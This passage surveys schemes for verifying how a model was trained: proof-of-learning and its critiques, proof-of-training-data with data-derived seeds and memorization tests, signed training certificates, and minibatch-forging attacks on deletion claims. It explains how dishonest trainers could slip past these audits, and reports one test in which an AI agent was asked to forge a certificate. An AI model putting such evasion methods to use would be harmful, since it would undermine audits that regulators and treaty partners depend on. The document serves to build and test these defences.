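All seven designers of the original protocol later co-wrote a critique of it, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022). The paper identifies three assumptions that would have to hold for the protocol to be secure against an outsider who has the final weights and knows the verifier's rules.

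One assumption is that an honest rerun of any step lands within a known distance, ε, of the saved result. The original protocol treated the noise as the same throughout training, so a single ε would suffice for every step. Fang and colleagues proved a weaker claim, that each step has a smallest tolerance that accepts a chosen share of honest reruns, say 99%. They reasoned that as the tolerance grows from zero, the share of honest reruns inside it rises from 0% to 100% without jumps, so it must pass through 99%. By the same reasoning, there is a largest tolerance that accepts no more than a chosen share of forged steps. If that tolerance is below the smallest one needed for honest reruns, no tolerance can meet both requirements.

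The right tolerance exists, but the proof doesn't give its value. It depends on the chip, the software and the stage of training, and finding it remains an open problem. A single fixed tolerance doesn't work for the whole run, because false records passed under it even when the verifier checked every update.

A verifier who checks five updates in each of 200 epochs makes 1,000 comparisons. If each comparison independently accepts honest work 99% of the time, an honest record has almost no chance of passing them all. To accept 99% of honest records, each comparison must accept honest work 99.999% of the time. This pushes the verifier towards a looser tolerance, which makes forgery easier.

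### A few updates standing for the rest

The protocol also assumes that a verifier can check some of the updates and draw a conclusion about all of them. Fang and colleagues call a subset of updates representative if it contains at least one invalid update whenever the full record does.

A representative subset always exists, in a trivial sense. If a record contains one false stretch, that stretch alone is representative. Finding it without rerunning everything is difficult, and Fang and colleagues leave open how to do so. They think a good selection rule would have to account for how updates depend on one another, whereas the original rule is based only on the size of each individual update.

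That original rule cannot be relied on to find a representative subset, because a trainer who knows the rule can influence which updates the verifier picks. Fang and colleagues tested a verifier that checked the five largest updates per epoch, and it never selected a false update. The original paper noted this risk and suggested checking more updates, adding some random ones, or occasionally testing the accuracy of the checkpoints. Random checks are harder to manipulate, but they catch a false update only with some probability.

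### No shortcut from the final weights

Finally, the protocol assumes that knowing where training ended doesn't make it cheaper to construct a valid path there. In symbols, for any method $F$ that takes the data $D$ and the final weights $w_T$ and returns a valid record,

$$\mathbb{E}[C(F(D, w_T))] \geq \mathbb{E}[C(P)]$$

where $C$ is the cost of computing a record and $P$ is a record from honest training. This is the stochastic spoofing problem, and it is open. Nobody has shown a shortcut for deep networks, and nobody has proved that there isn't one.

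The evidence favours the assumption. Fang and colleagues trained models that differed only in their random starts and data order. The final weights were about as far apart as the original reference distances, which is more than the length of the weight vectors. They also took a model with a different start and tested a step on each training example alone. No step brought the model closer to the target weights, either at the start or after 200 epochs. Since a minibatch step averages the steps of its examples, reordering the data seems unlikely to bring the model closer. Attempts with artificial data also failed.

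They also worked out that if honest runs all take about the same amount of computation, a shortcut that reliably found valid records with half as much would produce records that honest training almost never produces, so a verifier might be able to spot them. For simpler models whose loss has a single lowest point, everyone who trains to the end arrives at the same weights. A forger can therefore reach those weights by ordinary training, but this takes as much computation as an honest run.

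The false records that broke the protocol took little compute to produce and exploited its fixed tolerance and its rule for selecting which steps to rerun. They contained invalid steps, so they don't show whether there is a shortcut to producing a valid record. That question matters little for a white-box trainer, who already has a valid path to the final weights.

### Repairing the protocol

One fix is to let the verifier choose the checkpoint interval. A short interval lets less noise build up, so the tolerance can be small. Fang and colleagues criticise an earlier attack on the CIFAR-100 model because it assumed that the forger could set the interval at 100 steps, with a tolerance of a tenth of the reference distance. The attack no longer worked when they cut both by a factor of ten. A company that hires a trainer can easily write the interval into the contract, but a court hearing an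 ownership dispute years later has to work with whatever interval was recorded, unless the law or an industry standard had already set one.

Scaling the tolerance to the size of the update deals with a different weakness. Suppose ε is fixed at 0.5. Early in training the weights might move by 10 in one stretch, and a gap of 0.5 is a twentieth of that. Late in training they might move by only 0.4. The tolerance is then larger than the whole movement, and a pass tells the verifier almost nothing about what happened in that stretch. Fang and colleagues write $g$ for the recorded update and $g'$ for the recomputed one, and require

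$$\lVert g - g' \rVert < \alpha \cdot \min(\lVert g \rVert, \lVert g' \rVert)$$

The left side is the same gap as before, because both updates start from the same checkpoint. Only the limit has changed.

The new rule also limits how far the two updates can differ in direction. With $\alpha = 1$, the updates and the gap between them form a triangle in which the gap must be the shortest side, so the angle between the updates must be less than 60 degrees. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it must be less than 6 degrees. Even the 60-degree limit excludes almost all unrelated updates, because two unrelated directions in a space of 270,000 dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart. With $\alpha = 1$, the rule rejected every false record known at the time and accepted an honestly trained model whose learning rate was 100 times smaller than usual. Fang and colleagues don't claim that the rule is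 the best possible, or that a forger who knows it couldn't get around it.

Fang and colleagues also want the trainer to commit to all the data when submitting the record. A forger must then have data ready for every step, including the many the verifier will never check. The original protocol already asked for hashes of the data, but mainly for private datasets. Fang and colleagues would use hashes for every dataset and keep the data confidential. The trainer would send examples over a secure channel when the verifier needs them. Stricter schemes also fix the random seed and the data order before training.

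### Reconstructing data instead of rerunning on it

Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, complain that earlier designs rested on intuition and fell to simple tricks. They tried to describe every worthwhile forgery at once. In their definition, a training record has a rule for choosing the starting weights, a series of training algorithms $A_i$, a series of checkpoints $M_i$ and a series of datasets $D_i$, which must fit together:

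$$M_{i+1} = M_i + A_i(M_i, D_i) + z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is hardware noise below some fixed limit. The forger knows the model, the data, the settings and even the seed, but wants to use less compute than the honest trainer did.

They assume that any training procedure that doesn't use the target model needs at least as much computation to reach it as honest training did. They also assume that finding data that produce a particular update takes more computation than running the step, unless the step gives the same result for any data. From these assumptions, they prove that honest checkpoints depend more strongly on the training data than checkpoints from a manipulated algorithm do, as measured by mutual information (how much one thing reveals about another).

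Chang and colleagues propose a test that doesn't need the training data. The verifier constructs a small set of artificial images that would push a model along the recorded training path, trains fresh models on those images, and measures their accuracy on real test images. Accuracy should be higher if the record is honest.

They compared honest records with seven forged ones for each of three networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With the largest artificial sets (500 images for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for CIFAR-100), the honest record's accuracy was 1.07 to 1.41 times that of the best forgery. The margin was widest for the largest network on CIFAR-100, the harder dataset. With smaller sets, a forgery sometimes had the higher accuracy, in one case nearly twice that of the honest record.

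A margin of 7% is small for evidence in court. The test also works by picking the best of several competing records, which suits a dispute between two people who both claim a model, but it can't be used to assess a single record that nobody contests. The proof assumes that forgers have no shortcuts, so it doesn't establish whether they do.

Chang and colleagues also examined an existing scheme that judges a training record by six statistical properties of its checkpoints, without rerunning any steps. An honest record and a forged one scored the same on five properties, and the forgery looked more honest on the sixth. In *SciCheck*, a scheme for scientists who check one another's models, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) tested three detectors, based on other statistics, on fabricated runs. Each detector ranked a fabricated run as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56% of the time,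 where chance would give 50%. Statistics did expose cruder tampering, such as reversing the sign of some gradients, but only rerunning steps helped detect fabricated runs.

### Recent versions of the rerun

Newer schemes differ mostly in what has to match and how closely. Nguyen and colleagues divide the gap between the rerun and the saved result by the distance the weights moved, as in the scaled tolerance above, so an error of 1 means that the saved result is off by the entire movement. To set the tolerance, the verifier first trains its own model, reruns stretches of that training, and multiplies the largest error by ten. This worked badly for one type of network, whose operations are not exactly repeatable on a GPU, and the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. In one run, the trainer had computed only 35 of the 50 steps in a stretch, but the stretch passed because the error was 0.58 and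 the tolerance was 0.65.

*OVIG* compares gradients instead of weights. After rerunning a stretch of training, the verifier computes the gradient at its own final weights and at the saved ones, then checks whether the differences look like those between honest reruns on ten types of GPU. It checks the whole spread of differences because a single overall distance can hide a large change to a few weights. Under an attack designed to stay within the limits, the 2021 protocol failed in some settings even with a checkpoint at every step. *OVIG* withstood the attack with 2,000 steps between checkpoints, but it does not guarantee catching deviations too small to show up in the gradients.

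Other schemes require an exact match instead of allowing a tolerance. In *SEDULity* (2025), a blockchain scheme, verifiers rerun randomly chosen stages and compare hashes of the weights. Jia and colleagues had rejected hashing because the smallest rounding difference changes the hash completely. Comparing hashes therefore works only when training is exactly repeatable. Liu and Sharma replay some steps exactly by capturing each step as a self-contained program. They also fingerprint the weights at every step by projecting them onto a fixed set of directions and hashing the result. A false change to the weights must then either alter the fingerprint or spread over so many weights that a replay is likely to expose it.

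| Scheme | What has to match | Largest model tested | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Weights at the end of a stretch, within a fixed tolerance | ResNet-50 | No extra storage if the trainer already saves every epoch |
| Nguyen and colleagues | The same weights, with the gap divided by the distance moved | 500,000 weights | 1.5 to 2.3 times the cost of retraining |
| *OVIG* | Gradients at the end of a stretch | 4 billion weights, of which up to about 1 billion were trainable | 14.3% more computation than unverified training, not counting calibration |
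| Liu and Sharma | Fingerprints at every step, and some exact replays | 2 billion weights | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |

Most of the computation in Nguyen and colleagues' method goes into the verifier's own training run, and the rest includes fitting a statistical detector to that run. After that, rerunning the selected parts of a submission takes less than 1.5 seconds, but this was measured on models far smaller than any that would concern a regulator.

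If two parties have both run the same training and disagree about the result, the verifier doesn't have to guess which steps to check. In *Verde* (2025), a referee finds the first checkpoint at which their records differ. The parties rerun only the stretch before it, saving more often, and repeat the process until they have isolated a single step. With $N$ checkpoints at each level, the extra work is

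$$\frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{N^2} + \frac{1}{N^3} + \dots = \frac{1}{N-1}$$

of the original training. For the 6,000-step run with 60 checkpoints, that is about 102 steps. The drawback is that somebody has to pay for a second complete run.

Matching stretches are of little use if they come from a different model's training run. Nguyen and colleagues admit that their protocol, as described, would let someone submit stretches from one run and the final model from another. A verifier can prevent this with little computation by using hashes to check that each stretch begins where the previous one ended and that the last one ends at the submitted model. *OVIG* already requires these checks.

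*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes checking compliance with treaties by rerunning parts of training in a data centre that both sides trust. It states that these reruns can verify practically every property of a training run, including the data. That claim is too strong if a state can edit its own training record before handing it over, because a forged minibatch that gives nearly the same update would also pass the check.

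## Checking which data a trainer used

Rerunning training steps can show that somebody trained the model, but the verifier may also need to find out which data they used. A company might train on a collection that includes banned text, then hand over a record that lists only the permitted part.

### Proof-of-training-transcript

Shavit calls this problem proof-of-training-transcript. The verifier needs the original training record, or one very close to it, whereas a proof-of-learning only has to be a plausible record.

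In Shavit's definition, the verifier's procedure $V$ must accept the true record $P$ with high probability. A record counts as false if it adds or removes at least a set number of examples, or if its settings differ from the true ones by at least a set amount. The scheme is "F-hard" if no forging method $A$ that runs in less than $F$ time achieves

$$\Pr[V(A(P), w_T) = \text{accept}] > 1 - \delta$$

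where $w_T$ stands for the final weights and $\delta$ is a chosen number. Because this forger, unlike a thief, starts with $P$ and may spend more than the original run cost, Shavit considers the problem harder than proof-of-learning and wants $F$ to be as high as possible. The set number of examples also matters. If it is 100, a record that leaves out one person's file still counts as true.

A trainer could cheat by reporting a long run as several short ones and passing off the final weights of each as the random starting weights of the next. Shavit would prevent this by requiring every run to start from weights that a known generator produces from a short seed. Another possible weakness is that each chip in a large run holds only a shard of the weights. The log on an inspected chip therefore identifies only that shard, and a forger could submit a training record for any model that contains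 it. Shavit argues informally that this would help the forger little, because the invented weights in the rest of the model would also need a believable training history.

Shavit left the problem open, then worked with Choi and Duvenaud on a narrower one that concerns only the data.

### Uniqueness and faithfulness

Choi and colleagues define a proof-of-training-data with two formulas. Write $D^*$ for the data the trainer really used, $M^*$ for the settings (here including the seeds), $J^*$ for the evidence it saved, which in practice means the checkpoints, and $W^*$ for the final weights. The verifier's procedure $V$ gives 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, and $c$ stands for the verifier's own random choices. An honest trainer must pass:

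$$\Pr[V(D^*, M^*, J^*, W^*, c) = 1] \geq 1 - \delta_1$$

A forger who knows the whole truth may produce any false account $(D, M, J)$ that is feasible to compute, with $D \neq D^*$, and must fail:

$$\Pr[V(D, M, J, W^*, c) = 0] \geq 1 - \delta_2$$

Both error rates are far below one half. The formulas are completeness and soundness, applied to the data claim.

Taken literally, $D \neq D^*$ holds even when the datasets differ by a single example. Choi and colleagues don't claim to detect every such difference. They think deep learning theory is too undeveloped to prove anything about every possible forger, so they collect attacks and build tests that defeat those attacks.

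The first version of their paper divides the task into two requirements. Uniqueness means that the trainer can't find a second dataset on which honest training would produce the same final weights. Otherwise, the trainer could submit a record of training on that second dataset, and the verifier could rerun every step without finding an error, because the record would describe a valid training run that never took place. Faithfulness means that the verifier catches checkpoints that could not have come from training on the stated data.

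Rerunning training steps helps check that a record is faithful, but not that it is unique. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expresses confidence in reruns but says in a note that it may be impossible to know that a given record is the only feasible one. Choi and colleagues address this problem by restricting which training runs count as legitimate, which makes a second feasible dataset very hard to find.

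### A seed made from the data

The restriction is that the trainer may not choose its own starting weights or data order. Both have to follow from the dataset, in these steps:

1. The trainer hashes every example, $d_1$ to $d_n$.
2. It joins the hashes together, adds a 32-bit number $s_{\text{rand}}$ of its own choosing, and hashes the result to get the seed:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \dots \circ H(d_n) \circ s_{\text{rand}}\big)$$

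3. One public generator turns the seed into the starting weights, and another turns it into the order of the examples.
4. The trainer holds back the last examples in that order and never trains on them. The verifier will need them later for comparison.
5. The verifier recomputes the seed from the data, or from the hashes alone, and checks that the first checkpoint and the order of the examples are the ones it produces.

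The number $s_{\text{rand}}$ lets the trainer run several experiments on the same data. Changing one bit of one example changes the seed, which changes the starting weights and the entire data order. If a trainer drops an example from the list after training, the old checkpoints will no longer match the list.

This rules out starting weights chosen to lie close to a target, which could pass the looser statistical test in the original proof-of-learning. It also rules out artificial examples designed to push the weights in a particular direction. A forger would need to know the current weights to design such an example, but those weights depend on the seed, which depends on the example. Forgers also can't steer the weights by reordering real examples, because the seed determines the order. Since the seed comes from the data, nobody needs a timestamp to show that the trainer did not pick the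 order afterwards.

A trainer can still try many seeds. There are about 4 billion values of $s_{\text{rand}}$, and trivial edits to the data give more, but each attempt is a new random draw. A forger could search all 3.6 million possible orders of ten examples, but 60,000 examples have far too many orders to search.

Choi and colleagues argue informally that honest training from one of those draws is very unlikely to produce the same final weights as the forbidden run. The units in a hidden layer of a neural network can swap places, along with their weights, without changing what the network does. A layer of 100 units has about $10^{158}$ such arrangements. Random starting weights are equally likely to lead to any of them, so if the arrangements are far apart, the chance of ending near one particular target is tiny. In some simple models, such as those with a single linear layer, the arrangements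 are not far apart and the argument fails.

The seed doesn't stop a trainer from inserting a second, undeclared dataset between the declared minibatches, because the declared examples still appear in the right order. It also wouldn't stop a trainer from using artificial examples that produced the same gradient at almost any weights, though nobody knows how to make any. As with Shavit's early commitment, the biggest gap is reinforcement learning. The trainer can make a new seed for each batch if the data arrive in large batches, but the method does not apply if the model generates the data as it trains.

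### The memorization test

The verifier can compare the first checkpoint with the seed exactly, but it cannot directly confirm that the trainer followed the prescribed order. To check the order and catch invented checkpoints, Choi and colleagues use the fact that a model fits an example best just after training on it, an advantage that then fades.

To measure this, take the average loss on the held-back examples $D_v$ and subtract the loss on the example $d$:

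$$\text{mem}(d, W) = \mathbb{E}_{d' \in D_v}[L(d', W)] - L(d, W)$$

The test looks at how much this value jumps between one checkpoint and the next:

$$\Delta(d, i) = \text{mem}(d, W_i) - \text{mem}(d, W_{i-1})$$

where $W_i$ is the $i$-th checkpoint. Suppose the average held-back loss falls from 3.0 to 2.9 over a stretch of training, while the loss on one example falls from 3.1 to 2.6. Its memorization rises from −0.1 to 0.3, a jump of 0.4, which suggests that the trainer used it in that stretch.

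Some examples are easier to learn than others, so the verifier tests a sample rather than relying on one. To check the order, it counts how many of the examples assigned to a stretch jumped by more than the median for the whole dataset. If the recorded order is wrong, about half should exceed the median, and in a sample of 100, 65 or more would do so only about 0.2% of the time. The method can't show where in a stretch an example appeared, so the trainer must save at least two checkpoints per epoch.

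A similar comparison gives an estimate of how much declared data the trainer skipped. Skipped examples should behave like held-back ones, so a tenth of them should fall among the lowest tenth of held-back jumps. Examples that the trainer did use should almost never fall that low. The estimate is

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{share of declared examples in the lowest tenth}}{\text{share of held-back examples in the lowest tenth}}$$

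If the trainer skipped 500 of the 10,000 examples in one stretch of the 6,000-step run, about 50 of the skipped examples should fall in the lowest tenth. Those 50 are 0.5% of the stretch, and dividing 0.5% by 10% gives 5%, the share that the trainer skipped. If some of the examples the trainer used also fall that low, $\lambda$ comes out higher, so Choi and colleagues treat it as an upper limit.

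This limit isn't strict, however, because the derivation assumes that the trainer skipped examples at random, and a company that leaves out the safety examples isn't skipping at random. Sampling error is also a problem. A 1% sample of this stretch would contain five skipped examples, with an average of half an example in the lowest tenth, so for a run this small a verifier would have to test far more than 1% of the data.

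### How small a lie the tests expose

The main experiments used GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights. Choi and colleagues trained it for 18,000 steps on 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also tested three Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. Pythia's developer had published the models' checkpoints and the exact order of their training data.

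On average, GPT-2 showed the most memorization of each segment of its training data at the next checkpoint after training on it. The effect was often visible in a sample of 1% of the data, and sometimes in 0.1%. It also appeared in a two-epoch run, and it disappeared when the verifier used the wrong data order. The effect was clearer in larger models. In the smallest Pythia model, it faded towards the end of training as the learning rate fell, and the estimate of omitted data was too loose to be useful even when the training was honest.

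Better evidence has since come from larger models. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model descended from a known training run. For more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion weights, they measured how strongly the probability each model gave to the original training examples correlated with the order in which the original run had used them. In all but six cases, a correlation that strong would arise by chance at most about once in 100 million times. So traces of the order survive to the end of training and through later fine-tuning. But the results for individual examples were noisy, and the trend became clear only over many of them.

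Choi and colleagues then simulated dishonest trainers. These are the smallest changes they tried:

| Lie | Smallest amount tried | Model | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping declared text | 5% of one stretch | GPT-2 | The omission estimate, from 1% of the data |
| Adding text from another source (computer code) | 5% of one stretch | GPT-2 | An unusually large weight change, then a rerun |
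| Adding text from the same source | 50% of one stretch | GPT-2 | An unusually large weight change, then a rerun |
| Adding text from the same source | 1/32 of one stretch | Pythia, 70 million weights | A rerun |

Five per cent of a stretch sounds small, but here it is about 25 million tokens.

The tests also detected checkpoints that did not come from the claimed training run. When the record switched from one GPT-2 run to another halfway through, the weights jumped, and the model after the jump showed no memorization of the training data from before it. A forger can hide the jump by inventing checkpoints on a straight line between two real ones, and can even place them so that the loss falls smoothly, but these checkpoints failed the memorization test.

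The method is weakest at detecting added data. The memorization test found nothing even when the trainer added 50% more text, because the verifier can't test examples it doesn't know about. Instead, the verifier has to look for stretches of training in which the weights changed too much and rerun them. If the trainer spreads the extra text over the whole run, no stretch stands out, so the verifier also reruns a few at random. If the trainer skips as much declared text as it adds, the weight change looks normal, but the verifier's estimate of omitted text rises. A trainer might also temporarily lower the learning rate to shrink the weight change, an attack Choi and colleagues leave for later work. They concede that a modest amount of extra data in a few stretches would go undetected, and that the method can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors (inputs that trigger hidden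 behaviour).

The method is at least cheap. For each stretch, the verifier computes losses on the declared examples at two checkpoints, on held-back examples, and on random examples from the rest of training. That makes four sets, each the size of 1% of the data, and computing a loss takes about a third as much work as a training step:

$$4 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 1.3\%$$

of the original training compute. Reruns cost extra. Repeating just one of GPT-2's 18 stretches would add 5.6%, so 1.3% is the price of a check that finds nothing suspicious and reruns nothing.

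A later review, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), calls the seeded start and order powerful defences but notes that the experimental tests have been limited. It also raises an attack that Choi and colleagues did not explicitly address, in which the trainer's code is dishonest. A program that claims to train a model could simply overwrite the weights with values hidden in the "data", and a verifier who reran it would get a perfect match. The review suggests that the verifier insist on code with the structure of gradient descent,

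$$W_{i+1} = W_i + u(g_1, \dots, g_i)$$

where each $g$ is a gradient of the loss and $u$ is a simple update rule. The verifier would connect the parts of the program itself and could compute the gradients with its own code. The trainer could then hide a trick only in the code that computes the loss, which leaves much less to inspect.

### A certificate written during training

Liu and Sharma's system, Training Witnesses, does its checking during training. An attesting program on the trainer's machine writes a certificate with an entry for every step. Reruns also take place on that machine, so the verifier only has to read the certificate, which it can do on one core of an ordinary processor. Choi and colleagues' verifier, by contrast, needs hardware that can repeat parts of the training.

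Before each training step, the program records a sketch of the current weights, a hash of the optimizer state, and fingerprints of the minibatch. The trainer runs the step, and the program records the new sketch and hash. The program then computes a random number from everything recorded so far and uses it to decide whether to replay the step, so the trainer has to commit to a result before it learns whether the program will check it. In the experiments, the chance of a replay was 1%. In a replay, the program repeats the step and compares the sketch, the whole optimizer state, and one weight picked at random. At the end of each step, the program signs the entry with a key that it uses only once. Each entry contains a hash of the one before, so nobody can remove or change an entry without breaking the chain.

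To make this practical at every step, the program multiplies each weight matrix $\theta$ by a fixed, much narrower matrix $Q$ and hashes the product $\theta Q$. This hashed projection is called the sketch. If $Q$ reduces each row of weights to 20 numbers, a change to a row must alter at least 21 weights to leave those numbers the same.

To check whether a trainer used a document, a verifier computes fingerprints of its passages and looks for them in the certificate. A match is evidence of inclusion. If there is no match, and the chain and replays are valid, the verifier has evidence of exclusion, which memorization tests can't provide. But the fingerprints match only exact sequences of tokens, so a trainer who changed a word in every passage would produce no match, and a contributor whose medical notes had been paraphrased would be falsely reassured. The certificate can also reveal more than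 a trainer wants, since anyone who guesses a passage can check whether it was in the data.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. At the largest size, it took up to 19% more time and 11% more memory. They measured this on two GPUs that spent much of their time exchanging data, so the time figure understates the extra work. In simulated attacks that added, removed or swapped training text, the system was nearly certain to detect any change large enough to count as meaningful poisoning. The statistical tests of Choi and colleagues often missed the additions.

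Those attacks were spread evenly over the run, which makes them easier for random replay to catch. If each step has a 1% chance of being replayed, a trainer who falsifies 300 steps gets caught about 95% of the time, but one who falsifies a single step gets caught only 1% of the time. That single step could replace the weights with those of another model. As Liu and Sharma describe it, the certificate contains only hashes of the sketches, so a verifier couldn't tell from it how far the weights had jumped. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends running tests that take little compute on every stretch of training to catch this kind of substitution, because random sampling will probably miss it. A verifier who also had checkpoints could use Choi and colleagues' tests to look for the jump.

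### What is proved and what is assumed

Liu and Sharma prove that an honest trainer always gets a valid certificate. They also prove a limit on cheating. If the program replays each step with probability $p$, and a false step changes a share $a$ of the weights in a way that the sketch misses, then

$$\Pr[\text{the false step passes}] \leq 1 - p \cdot a$$

apart from the negligible chance of breaking the cryptography. For a false step that changes the sketch or the optimizer state, the limit is $1 - p$. The chances multiply, so a trainer who falsifies many steps will probably get caught.

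The guarantee is very weak for small hidden changes. If a trainer alters 21 of 2 billion weights, the guaranteed chance of detection is only about 1 in 10 billion. The evidence that such changes don't matter is experimental. Liu and Sharma tried to alter a 100-million-weight model's answers to chosen inputs while keeping its sketch the same, and the system detected every attempt they plotted. In a separate test, random weight changes that escaped detection had almost no effect on the model's output.

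The proofs also assume that the trainer gets only one attempt per run, so that it can't keep retraining until the replays miss every false step. Liu and Sharma add that retrying would be impractical, because at a 1% replay rate a cheater would need about 100 complete training runs to get one valid certificate. By their formula, that figure applies to a cheater with about 460 false steps, and one with a single false step would usually succeed the first time.

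The scheme also depends on the attesting program running correctly. Liu and Sharma's proofs assume a cryptographic guarantee of this. The working system, whose speed they measured, instead relies on the disguised program and the assumption that the trainer can't tamper with it. A trainer who extracted the program's hidden keys could sign any certificate. Part of the program also shares a Python interpreter with the trainer's own code, and Liu and Sharma describe their protection against interference there as best-effort. For their security test, they asked an AI agent, Kimi K3, to produce a valid but false certificate, and it failed after eight hours. That gives some reassurance for a research leaderboard, the system's intended use, but a government checking a rival's training would want much more.

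The certificate also doesn't cover the starting weights. The verifier gets a copy of them but can't tell from it what data, if any, went into them. Choi and colleagues' seed would solve this problem for a model trained from scratch, but a fine-tuned model would still need a separate proof for its starting weights, of the kind Jia and colleagues ask for.

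## Checking a deletion claim from the training record

To check a proof-of-unlearning, the verifier searches the new record's minibatch lists for the hash of the deleted example and then reruns some of the steps. The search takes seconds but shows only what the trainer wrote down, so the verifier relies on the reruns to test whether the record is accurate. Thudi and colleagues object that a trainer who holds the true record may be able to pass the reruns without retraining the model.

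### One set of checkpoints, two sets of data

Write $w_i$ for the weights before step $i$, and $g(w_i, x_i)$ for the weights that the update rule produces from them and the listed minibatch $x_i$. Thudi and colleagues call a record with a checkpoint after every step valid within tolerance ε if each step passes the usual rerun test:

$$\lVert w_{i+1} - g(w_i, x_i) \rVert \leq \varepsilon$$

A forging map $B$ takes any exact record on a dataset $D$ and turns it into a record on another dataset $D'$:

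$$B: \{(w_i, x_i)\} \longmapsto \{(w_i, \tilde{x}_i)\}$$

The map keeps the checkpoints and replaces only the minibatches. Each substitute $\tilde{x}_i$ must come from $D'$ and keep the record valid within ε. If such a map exists, $D'$ is said to forge $D$. In a false deletion, $D$ is the full set of 60,000 examples and $D'$ is the same set without the person's example.

Duplicates are the simplest case. If $D'$ contains a second copy of the deleted example, replacing the example with that copy changes nothing. A similar example may also work. If moving an example by some distance changes the update by at most $L$ times that distance, then any substitute within a distance of less than $\varepsilon / L$ from the original leaves the record valid, where $\varepsilon$ is the verifier's tolerance. Halving the tolerance therefore halves the distance within which a substitute is guaranteed to pass.

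### How large a minibatch the theorem needs

Most people's data have no near-duplicate in the dataset, so the trainer would need a different minibatch that gives almost the same update. Thudi and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability that such minibatches exist, assuming that $D$ and $D'$ are separate random samples from the same source.

Each example, used alone, would move the weights somewhere. Let $\mu$ be the average result and $\sigma^2$ the variance around it, added up over all the weights. A minibatch averages $b$ examples, which divides the variance by $b$. Chebyshev's inequality, a general limit on how often a random quantity strays far from its average, then gives

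$$\Pr\left[\lVert g(w, x) - \mu \rVert \geq \varepsilon\right] \leq \frac{\sigma^2}{b\varepsilon^2}$$

If two minibatches both land within ε of $\mu$, they land within 2ε of each other, and either can stand in for the other. Let $D'$ contain $n$ minibatches, let the longest record have $m$ steps, and let $\alpha$ be the number of records to forge. The probability that $D'$ forges $D$ within a tolerance of 2ε is at least

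$$\left[\left(1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{b\varepsilon^2}\right)\left(1 - \left(\frac{\sigma^2}{b\varepsilon^2}\right)^{n}\right)\right]^{m\alpha}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is now the largest variance at any checkpoint. The left-hand factor is for the original minibatch landing near $\mu$, and the right-hand factor is for at least one of the $n$ possible substitutes doing so. Both have to happen at every step of every record, hence the exponent.

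Suppose $\sigma^2/(b\varepsilon^2)$ is 0.01. With hundreds of minibatches to choose from, the right-hand factor is practically 1. An owner who wants to fake one deletion has one record to forge, so $\alpha$ is 1. If only the 10 steps that used the person's example need substitutes, the same reasoning with $m = 10$ gives a lower bound of $0.99^{10}$, or about 0.90, on the probability of success. If the two datasets have nothing in common, all 6,000 steps need substitutes and the lower bound is $0.99^{6000}$, or about $10^{-26}$. Forging all 6,000 steps may be far more likely to succeed than this bound, but nothing in the theorem implies that it is.

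If $\sigma^2 = 10^{-4}$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, the ratio is $10^8/b$, so reducing it even to 0.01 takes a minibatch of $10^{10}$ examples. The trainer in the running example has only 60,000 examples and uses 100 at a time, which makes the ratio a million. The inequality gives no information once the ratio is above 1.

With the same variance and minibatches of 100, the theorem does apply if ε is 0.01, which means a tolerance of 0.02. But two minibatches picked at random typically give results only about 0.0014 apart. A verifier with that tolerance would accept nearly any minibatch, so the trainer wouldn't need to search for one.

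Thudi and colleagues also prove an existence theorem that assumes the trainer can make minibatches arbitrarily large and keep collecting new examples forever. For any tolerance above zero and almost any dataset $D$, there is a larger dataset containing $D$ that can be forged using another dataset with which it shares no examples. They conclude that unlearning is not well defined over training records, because a general definition fails if records fail for even one dataset.

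The theorem's logic holds, but its conditions are far from those of any real trainer. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, object that nobody can sample indefinitely, and that only a finite number of digital images exist, whereas the theorem assumes that every individual example has zero probability. The theorem also concerns a larger dataset than the one the trainer used, which is little help to a trainer whose run is over. And it rules out a tolerance of exactly zero because of rounding, although reruns of Open-1B now match to the last bit. Thudi and colleagues concede that they haven't shown what the forgeable datasets look like. They have proved that forging is possible in a limit, but only experiments can show how easy it is for a given model.

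### What forging costs

Their own experiment used LeNet-5, a small image-recognition network, and MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits. For each training step that had used a particular image, they assembled random minibatches without it and kept the one that gave the closest update to the original. With minibatches of 1,000, the gap between the saved checkpoint and the forged one was about $10^{-6}$ in 100 trials with different images and stages of training. In a separate comparison of minibatch sizes, the gap shrank by several orders of magnitude as the minibatches grew, but levelled off nearer $10^{-5}$. When they drew substitutes from only 1,000 of the images, the gap stayed below $10^{-4}$, which suggests that an owner could try to claim the deletion of nearly the whole dataset.

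These results are for a random sample of steps in a very small network, before any hardware noise. They show that close substitutes exist at ordinary minibatch sizes, which the theorem could not establish. But Suliman and colleagues found that the gaps are usually too large to pass for rounding error.

Forging also takes computation. Testing one candidate minibatch costs as much as one step of training, so trying $M$ candidates for each of the 10 affected steps costs $10M$ steps. Retraining costs 6,000. Once $M$ exceeds 600, the trainer would have spent less by retraining honestly. The break-even point depends on the circumstances:

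| Case, with ten epochs of training | Steps to forge | Steps to retrain | Candidates per step at which the costs are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One example, minibatches of 100 | 10 | 6,000 | 600 |
| One example, minibatches of 1,000 | 10 | 600 | 60 |
| One example, 20 separately trained shards | 10 | 300 | 30 |
| 100 examples, minibatches of 100 | About 1,000 | 6,000 | About 6 |

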